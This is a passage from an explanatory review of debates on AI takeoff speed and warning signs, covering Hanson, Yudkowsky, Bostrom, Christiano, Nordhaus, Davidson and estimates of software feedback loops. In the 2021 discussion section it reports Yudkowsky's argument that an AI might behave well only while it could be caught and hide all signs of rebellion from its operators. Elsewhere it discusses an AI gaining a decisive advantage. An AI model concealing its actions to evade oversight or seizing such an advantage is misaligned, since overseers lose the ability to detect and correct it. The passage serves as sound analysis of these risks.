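| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | 0.094 |

The speed-up for hunting is measured against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The exponents fit what historians know. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land, so farming displaced hunting quickly. Industry and farming helped each other, so the shift to industry was gradual. The model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

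Hanson then supposed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the previous three. Dividing 6.3 years by the size of each gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He was less sure of the date. The next mode should have arrived by 1996 if industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, but the date would be 2072 if it lasted for as many as brain growth did.

People would see such a transition only shortly before it overwhelmed them. In the 2004 essay that Finney reposted, Hanson imagined a change as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, beginning around 2041. The economy grows by 6 percent in 2040, and in 2041 the growth rate rises by no more than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth is then 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. The official figures for 2043 would appear in 2044, when the economy was already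 growing by 50 percent a year. Hanson noted in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that a transition as abrupt as the one to farming would give people even less time.

Parts of the economy might give earlier warning than total output, because a new growth mode exists on a small scale before it affects the total. In 1750, when world output doubled about once a century, the number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years, roughly the pace the whole economy later reached. Hanson took this as weak evidence that science drives the industrial mode. But he acknowledged that such growth is an unreliable warning sign, because many activities grow quickly for a while and almost all of them slow down before they change the economy.

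### What so few transitions can show

The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is far too narrow. If past and future speed-ups are independent draws from one distribution, as Hanson assumes, the chance that the next falls within the range of the previous n is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With three past speed-ups, that chance is one half. Excluding brains, which are not a kind of economic output, leaves two speed-ups and a chance of one third.

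The choice of curve matters at least as much. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 percent. This curve needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to get from farming to industry. The same reasoning then puts the next doubling time between about 18 days and four years. So two curves that fit the past almost equally well can give next doubling times that differ by a factor of up to about a hundred. Hanson's own estimates also changed. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days (Hanson 2000, abstract).

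He also tested both curves on the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The curve he preferred predicted 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of the industrial mode at about 2060 instead of 2020.

The approach to a six-year doubling time has not happened on schedule. In the preferred curve, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, so growth that year is the average of their two rates, about 5.7 percent. World output grew by about 3 percent a year just before and after the 2020 pandemic. The two figures are not quite comparable, because DeLong's estimates include an extra fourfold rise in output per head since 1800, which he added "somewhat arbitrarily" to allow for new kinds of goods. That adds about 0.7 percent a year, which is too little to close the gap.

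Growth may not have come in steps at all. Roodman (2020) built a statistical model in which growth tends to accelerate continuously, with random disturbances, and it fits most of the record since 10,000 BC well. But the growth surge of the nineteenth century and the steady growth of recent decades are both surprising under his model. Hanson's step model accounts for these two periods more naturally, but it needs a separate explanation for each step.

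Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's forecast ignored what the next innovation would be. He argued that one estimate could not be right both for successive drugs that each added five IQ points, which might shorten the doubling time to seven years, and for a self-improving AI, which would not be limited to a doubling time of one month. Hanson answered that his figure was an average over innovations he could not foresee, and that he did not expect them all to have the same effect. He also gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. With those qualifications, the model is a reasonable argument that growth could speed up enormously, but it provides very little information about how this would happen and none about whether one project could do it alone.

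### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that last question on a blog they shared in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local increase in an AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes his definition, in which the increase takes weeks or hours and leaves the AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around".

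Hanson thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He understood Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10 percent. Both expected machine intelligence to have an enormous effect and thought it more likely than not that it would arrive within a century.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed on much of the framework. Hanson listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks if competitors can copy one another or share technical standards, or if they buy from each other, because suppliers then gain from the winner's success. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added a few. The most important was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to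 its own further work.

Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had any of these. Hanson thought that if any small group could outpace the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one should have. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights that builders and users accumulate over years.

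Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart*, he granted that the mouse made people more productive but denied that it made them much better at producing further gains. If new tools double the speed of tasks that take up a tenth of a team's time, the team finishes 5 percent sooner, and the next set of tools arrives hardly any faster. This explains why Engelbart failed and leaves open the possibility that an AI could succeed. But it also removes the nearest thing to a precedent, since no team had ever had a loop as strong as Yudkowsky's argument required.

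His best example was the origin of life. For billions of years, he wrote, no process in the universe searched for better designs. Then a molecule or a small group of molecules happened to copy itself, with occasional errors. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and everything alive today descends from that first replicator. No other molecule caught up with it or shared in its success by contributing to it.

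Hanson accepted almost all of this history but drew a different lesson. He argued that early life eliminated its rivals, while farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers, mainly because information had become easier to copy. A neighbouring tribe could see a field of grain and plant its own, whereas the other molecules in the pool could not copy the first replicator. On this view, AI companies resemble the farmers because engineers change jobs and read each other's papers.

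Yudkowsky also returned to his 1998 argument that AI would be a new case because it could redesign itself. He answered the objection that each further gain might be exponentially harder by arguing that natural selection had produced human brains under roughly constant pressure, and that each step had not taken exponentially longer than the one before.

Hanson correctly objected that this was a theory about speed, and that Yudkowsky had not yet derived anything from it about how unequal the transition would be. If ten projects can all build self-improving systems, they may all accelerate together. For one to get far ahead, it must also reach the crucial design well before the others and keep them from copying it.

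In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further, the radiation rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered it out another twelve inches and predicted, correctly, that this time the radiation would keep climbing. The episode shows that a small step across a threshold can have a very different result from the small steps before it. But it supports Hanson on another point, because the reactor produced only about half a watt that afternoon, and building the bomb took two and a half more years and some of the largest factories in the country.

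Hanson and Yudkowsky had mainly considered hand-coded programs and brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Hanson expected emulations to come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's scenario less likely. Today's leading systems mostly share one basic design, and their developers buy chips from a handful of suppliers. Both facts favour Hanson because they make copying easier and spread the gains. Yudkowsky's case depends on the strength of the self-improvement loop, which remained unmeasured.

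### Bostrom's rate equation

When Yudkowsky announced a longer technical report on the subject in 2013, he hoped that economists would take up its open problems. The following year, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offered a simple equation in which both positions can be written:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skill-weighted effort put into improving a system. It comes from the project that owns the system, from the rest of the world and, increasingly, from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed for each further unit of improvement. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. In these terms, Hanson expected the rest of the world to keep supplying most of the effort, and Yudkowsky expected a crossover while recalcitrance was still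 low.

The equation is closer to a definition than to a law, because recalcitrance is simply whatever effort turns out to be needed per unit of progress. It is still useful for seeing how much depends on that quantity. Let I be the system's ability, equal to 1 at the crossover. Let the system supply effort equal to I, while everyone else together supplies 1. With R for recalcitrance and time in years,

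dI/dt = (1 + I)/R.

Suppose R is 1 at the crossover, so that people working without the system would need a year to raise its ability by 1. If R stays at 1, going from I = 1 to I = 100 takes ln(101/2), or 3.9 years. The table compares this time with the times when R is proportional to I and when R is inversely proportional to I.

| Recalcitrance | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
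| Rises, R = I | 7.3 years | 88 years | 95 years |
| Constant, R = 1 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Falls, R = 1/I | 7 months | 1 month | 8 months |

All three systems are equally good at the crossover and receive the same outside help. On Bostrom's scale, the first takeoff is slow and the other two are moderate. A fast takeoff, lasting days at most, would need very low recalcitrance from the start. If R were constant at one day instead of one year, the same hundredfold gain would take 3.9 days. Bostrom thought this could happen if programmers had everything they needed except one insight, and had built far more computing power than the finished system required.

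In a slow takeoff, Bostrom wrote, the news would get out, and governments would have time to train experts, pass laws and correct their mistakes. In a moderate takeoff, they could respond only with existing institutions, and a secret state programme might keep most people from knowing. In a fast takeoff, nobody would have time to organise a response, and people might notice nothing unusual until the outcome was settled. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff improbable.

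Speed also affects locality. Bostrom found that in past races for important technologies, the nearest rival was typically a few months to a few years behind. A takeoff that lasted days would probably be over before a second project began its own, while one that lasted decades would involve many projects. A moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several.

Hanson was not persuaded. He responded to the book with a blog post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom", which is listed on the wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

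### How closely rivals follow in 2026

Hanson's claim that advances leak can now be compared with data on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on the index is 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months and 7 points. The one-month increase is too small to establish a trend.

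A different index gives a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. This method measures how long ago a closed model first reached the same level, so it does not show how far ahead the best closed model is now. On the day of the comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leading closed model scored 60.

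The true lag may be longer. According to *How far behind are open models*, it is almost twice as long on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, as on public ones. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

Even a lag of eight months is short, which supports Hanson's view. No company has kept a released capability to itself for long, partly because rivals copy it, and those with similar methods and chips may also reach the same result independently. Developers with access to a closed model can learn from it by training their own on its answers, a technique known as distillation, but they can't do this without access.

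As with Sandberg's leaders and followers, a rival a short time behind the leader stays close in ability only while growth is fairly steady. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path in the table above exactly four months behind. When the leader's ability reaches 100, the rival's is 99.7 if recalcitrance rises, 71 if it is constant and 2.4 if it falls. In the last case the leader is about forty times as capable as the rival, even though the rival will reach 100 four months later.

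Epoch's comparison cannot show whether anything like this has begun, because it covers only systems that outsiders can test. Its table lists one system marked as unreleased, a mathematics assistant from Google DeepMind, without a score. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open developers matched it four months after release, the published lag would be four months, but the actual lag would be seven.

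## Which signs would come first? Proposed tests, 2017-2023

Outsiders who cannot test a company's unreleased models need another sign that a takeoff is near. Between 2017 and 2023, several writers tried to specify such signs in advance, and Yudkowsky argued that none of these signs would convince everybody in time.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Smoke entered a room while students filled in questionnaires. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting,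 so they all saw only calm faces.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by breaking this deadlock. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would do the same for AI. There would be earlier signs, but people could always dispute what they meant.

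In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. He thinks the phrase mostly means that the speaker cannot see how to do it, and even leading researchers can feel that way until shortly before they succeed. Everyone else feels that way for longer, because the date depends on what the best-informed project knows.

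The predictions in these examples were all wrong in the same direction, but experts have also been too optimistic. Homi Bhabha, who chaired a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would control fusion power within two decades. Unlike Fermi, his colleague Leo Szilard found a 10 percent chance of a chain reaction alarming, and he helped draft the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. This history supports Yudkowsky's claim that experts will disagree until late, but it also shows that a few people can get a government's attention before experts agree.

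His evidence about AI researchers is more direct. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not perform within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60 percent on these puzzles. The Winograd forecast held, but programs reached about 90 percent in 2019, soon after the two years were up.

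A survey of 352 researchers gave another sign that long forecasts had little basis. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 44 years, while those asked a similar-sounding question, when machines could take over every occupation, gave 121 years. A commenter on the essay suggested that the second group answered later because they had first estimated when machines could do a series of increasingly difficult jobs. The gap persists in the latest large survey, which, according to Sarma and colleagues, gives medians of 2047 and 2116 for similar questions.

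### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but she doubted that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to go. Grace suspected that alarms mostly help by waking people who have seen no smoke, and by invoking a rule that an authority made earlier.

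She argues that societies usually respond to danger without a decisive moment. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that chemicals called CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Countries began to ban some uses of CFCs years before scientists found the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Biologists who worried about combining genes from different organisms persuaded enough colleagues to hold a conference at Asilomar in 1975, although some scientists opposed them throughout. Even after the bombing of Hiroshima, perhaps the clearest alarm in history, Japan did not surrender in the three days before the United States bombed Nagasaki.

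Grace describes how people respond to danger better than Yudkowsky does, but the responses in her examples took time. The first paper on CFCs and ozone appeared in 1974, and the international treaty to restrict CFCs came thirteen years later. Gradual persuasion might work during a long approach to AGI but fail completely if most of the evidence arrived in the final year.

She also points out that people build fire alarms. A university official can write an evacuation rule in advance without looking frightened, and people can later follow it without looking frightened. Sarma and colleagues propose a similar rule for governments, which would reassess their plans when AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. Officials could agree to this rule even if they disagreed about how near AGI was.

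In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Concern about this risk had become respectable without a single event that everyone accepted as proof, much as Grace had expected. The signatories still disagreed about how soon the danger would come, and Yudkowsky had predicted that this disagreement would last.

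### Christiano's doublings

Christiano wanted a sign that did not depend on anyone's opinion of how intelligent a machine was, so he chose economic growth. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that world output will probably complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, so someone will build it first. If the best version could transform the world, the worse one would already be extremely useful, and its owners would put it to work. Anyone who could raise the money to train a world-changing system could have made a fortune six months earlier from one that cost half as much. Growth should therefore pass through 30 percent a year on its way from 3 percent to 3,000 percent.

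"Slow" is relative, since a four-year doubling would be far faster than any the world economy has achieved. Christiano's slow takeoff would also disrupt ordinary life earlier than a fast one, because weaker systems would have large effects before superintelligence exists.

To see how a world passes or fails, suppose people produce 100 units in year 0 and 3 percent more each year, and AI output adds to theirs. In one world, AI output starts at 1.35 units and triples every year. In the other, it starts at 0.00137 units and grows tenfold every year. With these starting values, both economies first double within a single year between years 4 and 5.

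| Year | Output if AI triples yearly | Growth | Output if AI grows tenfold yearly | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 107 | 6% | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 118 | 10% | 106 | 3% |
| 3 | 146 | 23% | 111 | 4% |
| 4 | 222 | 52% | 126 | 14% |
| 5 | 444 | 100% | 253 | 100% |

In the first world, output grows 2.2-fold over the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. In the second, it grows by only 26 percent over those four years, so the takeoff is fast, although AI output follows a smooth curve in both.

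The test itself gives little warning, even in the slow world. The first four-year doubling there ends only about ten weeks before the one-year doubling begins, and statisticians would need longer than that to publish the figures. People would learn more from growth of 10 percent in year 2 and 23 percent in year 3. In the fast world, growth looks ordinary until year 4.

In this simple economy, the result depends on whether AI output grows more than about threefold a year. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently Christiano, made this point and guessed that AI revenue was then in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. He raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Most of that was for worlds near the boundary, and he gave less than 10 percent to a sudden leap.

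The commenter still had reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the sum implies. If people and AI make each other more productive, AI raises output before it can fully replace anyone. He thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that the need for people on long tasks would alone make the takeoff clearly slow. Someone replied that this effect is small enough to ignore, because the slowest part of a job limits the whole. A firm that automates 90 percent of a task and leaves the rest unchanged can finish it at most ten times as fast, and would gain far more by automating the rest.

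Individual technologies have often jumped ahead of their trends, but the world economy has rarely had a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, in which output doubles without first doubling over a period four times as long. AI Impacts found no such case since about 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this definition. The figures for dates as early as 3000 BC are rough estimates.

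### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that economic output was the wrong thing to watch. He cared most about a "point of no return", after which people trying to reduce the risks from AI could no longer do much about them. This could come well before growth accelerated, if AI gave one group a decisive advantage in weapons, hacking or persuasion, or gained one itself, or well after, if harmless automation raised growth while dangerous systems remained years away.

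Spanish forces and their local allies took the Aztec capital in 1521 and the Inca capital in 1533. The people who lived there lost control over their future nearly three centuries before economic growth took off in Europe, and world output figures would have shown nothing unusual at the time.

Kokotajlo also objected that "takeoff speed" lumped together questions that planners should ask separately. They need to know whether smaller accidents will come first, how many projects will be close to the lead, and how many people will take the danger seriously, and they can't learn any of this from a single growth figure.

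This is a strong case against using GDP as an alarm, but a weaker one against Christiano's argument. Christiano treated output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. If an AI could design decisive weapons, its weaker predecessors could probably do a great deal of paid engineering. But they would raise output only if firms had time to use them. If AI went from modestly useful to superhuman in two years, there would hardly be time for a four-year doubling of output, even if the technology improved without sudden jumps.

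### The discussion of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then debated it. Yudkowsky said he expected the economy to grow by about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought regulation would hold growth down until then. He wrote that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay. He also argued that an AI that could build houses would not help much where building them was illegal.

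He mainly disputed the claim that if a technology improves smoothly, its effects must also be smooth. He agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it must have nearly as much impact as the better one. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas had carried 10 percent of its transactions. Similarly, chimpanzees have no space programme, although their brains have most of what human brains have.

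Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do aim for usefulness, he argued, so they will look for general abilities while their systems are still weak and sell whatever they find. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that small changes in design can produce very broad abilities. Both points seem right, but we can't tell from either how many years would separate a profitable system from an overwhelming one.

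Yudkowsky also reused his nuclear reactor example from the debate with Hanson. In a pile of uranium, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001.

But a pile also gives warning before k reaches 1. If a steady source keeps adding neutrons, their number settles at

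1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

times what the source supplies in each generation. That is 10 times if k is 0.9, 100 times if k is 0.99 and 1,000 times if k is 0.999. Fermi's team could follow this rise on their counters and predict when the reaction would sustain itself. People walking past the building in Chicago could not. The comparison therefore supports Christiano on whether precursors exist and Yudkowsky on whether the public would see them.

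Yudkowsky added that an AI might hide early signs of rebellion. An AI that could conceal 95 percent of its actions from its operators would still have reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it misbehaved. It would no longer have that reason if it could conceal everything. The operators would therefore see no small rebellion before the large one, and might take the good behaviour as reassuring.

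Christiano and Yudkowsky found few near-term events on which their forecasts differed, but one was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought both forecasters equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. The result shows that AI's mathematical ability improved faster than Christiano expected. It is weak evidence about whether growth will speed up before superintelligence, and Christiano was less certain that it would than the debate suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

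### Nordhaus's seven tests

The economist William Nordhaus took a different approach in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He asked what national statistics would look like if information technology were about to make growth accelerate without limit, and then checked them, mostly with American data. He looked for seven signs:

- people spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest
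- productivity growth speeds up
- owners of capital receive a growing share of income
- capital grows faster and faster relative to output
- the prices of capital goods fall faster and faster
- information technology makes up a growing share of capital
- wages rise faster and faster

The last sign appears in Nordhaus's model because people remain useful while everything else becomes abundant. Wages therefore soar even as labour's share of income shrinks, which may seem odd for an economy run by machines.

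The spending test depends on how readily buyers switch to whatever gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the relative price of information goods falls at a rate p, then

growth in (spending on information goods / other spending) ≈ (σ − 1)p.

Suppose the price of information goods falls by 10 percent a year. If σ is 1.5, relative spending on them rises by about 5 percent a year, and the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes increasingly important. If σ is 0.5, relative spending falls by 5 percent a year. People then spend most of their money on things that improve slowly, such as personal care, and these limit overall growth. Nordhaus found no general shift of spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest, so this test failed.

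The test of capital's share asks the same question about production. Let ε measure how easily firms can replace labour with capital, and let k be the growth rate of capital per worker. Then

growth in (capital income / labour income) ≈ (1 − 1/ε)k.

If ε is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent. Output per worker then grows almost as fast as capital per worker, and the extra output pays for more capital. With invented values of 1.25 for ε and 10 percent for k, the ratio rises by 2 percent a year. Capital's share would take about 130 years to go from 40 to 90 percent, while annual growth in output per worker would rise from 4 to 9 percent. If k were 50 percent, the same shift in capital's share would take 26 years.

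Two of the seven tests passed. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of information technology in capital. Nordhaus calculated that even these trends would take about a century to bring a singularity, and concluded that it was not near.

That was a fair reading of the economy up to the 2010s, but it is weaker as a forecast. He extended slow trends from a period before firms had AI that could do much office work, and the date is very sensitive to k, as the example above shows. Capital's share can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as weaker competition between firms. All seven tests depend on a transition spreading through markets, so they could not detect one that stayed inside a laboratory.

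### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) distinguishes capability takeoff (what AI can do) from impact takeoff (its effects on the world). Davidson credits Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch AI programmed the model and built an online version that lets readers change the assumptions.

The central quantity is effective compute, the number of operations used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Developers can raise it by spending more, buying better chips or improving the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training an AGI would take 10^36 operations with the algorithms of the time, about three trillion times what OpenAI had used for its language model GPT-3. He guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks would need 10,000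 times less. His other inputs include how quickly investment can grow, how much extra research improves chips and algorithms, and how much the tasks still done by people hold back the rest.

The length of the takeoff is then the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it:

T = G/v.

10,000 is four factors of ten, so G is 4. Suppose that each year developers triple their spending, chips improve 1.3-fold per dollar and algorithms become twice as efficient. At these invented rates, effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year, or about 0.9 factors of ten, so the path from 20 to 100 percent takes 4.5 years.

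AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this loop by supposing that a programming assistant does 1 percent of the work of building the next AI. Later systems do 2 percent, then 5, then 50, and an AGI could do all of it. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks in almost no time, and researchers move to the tasks that remain, research speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). The maximum is 1.25 times at 20 percent, twice at 50 percent and ten times at 90 percent. Much of the waiting therefore comes early, and AI takes over the last tasks quickly.

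Davidson's median estimate for crossing the gap was about three years, which would require effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year on average. Davidson thought AI would probably go from doing all cognitive tasks to superintelligence within another year, unless people deliberately slowed down.

Forecasters have since revised much of the model's basis. Its figure for AGI was based on a method that Cotra published in 2020, and in 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, a model that connects automation more closely to investment and output. Davidson later studied feedback from better software alone, without new chips. Because compute-centric models increasingly shape expectations and investment, Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test them as rigorously as climate models are tested.

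The 10,000-fold gap was the least supported number, since nobody had observed either end of it. A 100-fold gap would halve G and, at the same speed, about halve the takeoff time. The path is still useful to observers because it starts at a point they could look for, when AI is able to do a fifth of cognitive work, whether or not firms have adopted it.

### Before, during or afterwards

Whether a sign appears in time depends on the kind of transition. The table compares a takeoff that spreads through the economy over several years with one that happens inside a single project within months.

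| Sign | Economy-wide takeoff over years | Local takeoff over months |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins at Go or in a mathematics contest | Before, but people dispute what it means | Before, if the developer announces it |
| Nordhaus's trends in spending and capital | Before | Afterwards, if at all |
| AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks | At the start | At the start, but perhaps known only to the developer |
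| World output grows by more than 10 percent in a year | During | Afterwards, if at all |
| World output completes a four-year doubling | Late in the takeoff | Not before the takeoff ends |
| World output completes a one-year doubling | Afterwards, or very late | Afterwards, if at all |

The signs near the top come early but cause false alarms. Yudkowsky argues that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general ability. He took AlphaGo's victories at Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but he admitted that nobody knew whether they meant AGI was ten years away. A one-year doubling of world output would remove such doubt but leave very little time to act.

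Governments can partly avoid this problem by matching their response to the strength of the sign. A contest result might justify closer monitoring, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while more drastic steps would require stronger evidence. For a local takeoff, though, the stronger evidence in the table is economic and comes too late. The share of AI research that AI itself performs would be an earlier measure, and Sarma and colleagues consider it the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They think the laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders would do far worse inferring it from indirect signals.

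## Can AI improve itself before it spreads through society? 2024-2026

AI systems could take over most AI research while other industries still made little use of them. Between 2024 and 2026, economists and philosophers tried to estimate whether AI progress would then accelerate by itself or stall until the technology spread more widely.

### The software feedback loop

A software-only explosion would begin if AI systems took over AI research and the better algorithms they found kept speeding up that research on the same chips. The obstacle is that the easy improvements come first, as Hanson argued in 1998. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites removing duplicated text from training data as an example of a gain the field has already used up.

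Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of a system, or when it improves in some equally useful way. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort makes software four times as good.

Let S be the level of software and E the cumulative effort. By the definition of r, S is proportional to E^r, so E is proportional to S^(1/r). Doubling S requires extra effort of (2^(1/r) − 1)E, which is also proportional to S^(1/r). In the simplest model AI does all the research, so the effort supplied each month is proportional to S. The time a doubling takes is the effort it needs divided by the effort supplied each month, which makes it proportional to S^(1/r − 1). Each doubling therefore takes

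2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The factor is 0.71 if r is 2, and 1.35 if r is 0.7.

| Doubling | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2nd | 2.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 3rd | 2 months | 7.2 months |
| 5th | 1 month | 13 months |
| 10th | 5 days | 58 months |
| All ten | 13 months | 18 years |

If r is 1, every doubling takes four months. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and at r = 2 infinitely many would fit into less than 14 months.

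The research organisation Forethought adds two obstacles in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and they share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. As a result, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^p. Forethought's median estimate for p is 0.3, which would make progress 23 percent faster. The factor becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)), so progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but more gently.

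With p at 0.3 and the same four-month start, ten doublings take 26 months if r is 2 and 62 months if r is 0.7. But the first three take 10.9 and 13.2 months, respectively. AI progress is hard to measure precisely, so even a laboratory with all its own data might need more than a year to learn which of these loops it was in.

### Estimates of r

Forethought's best guess is that r will be about 1.2 when AI can fully automate AI research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Forethought doubles this figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, and raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers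 could no longer look for algorithms suited to ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because improvements will probably be harder to find by 2030.

The result is sensitive to each step. The doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 with the other steps unchanged gives an r of almost exactly 1.

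Other researchers have used different data. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill analysed language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The table shows their results alongside those of Forethought and Tadepalli.

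| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
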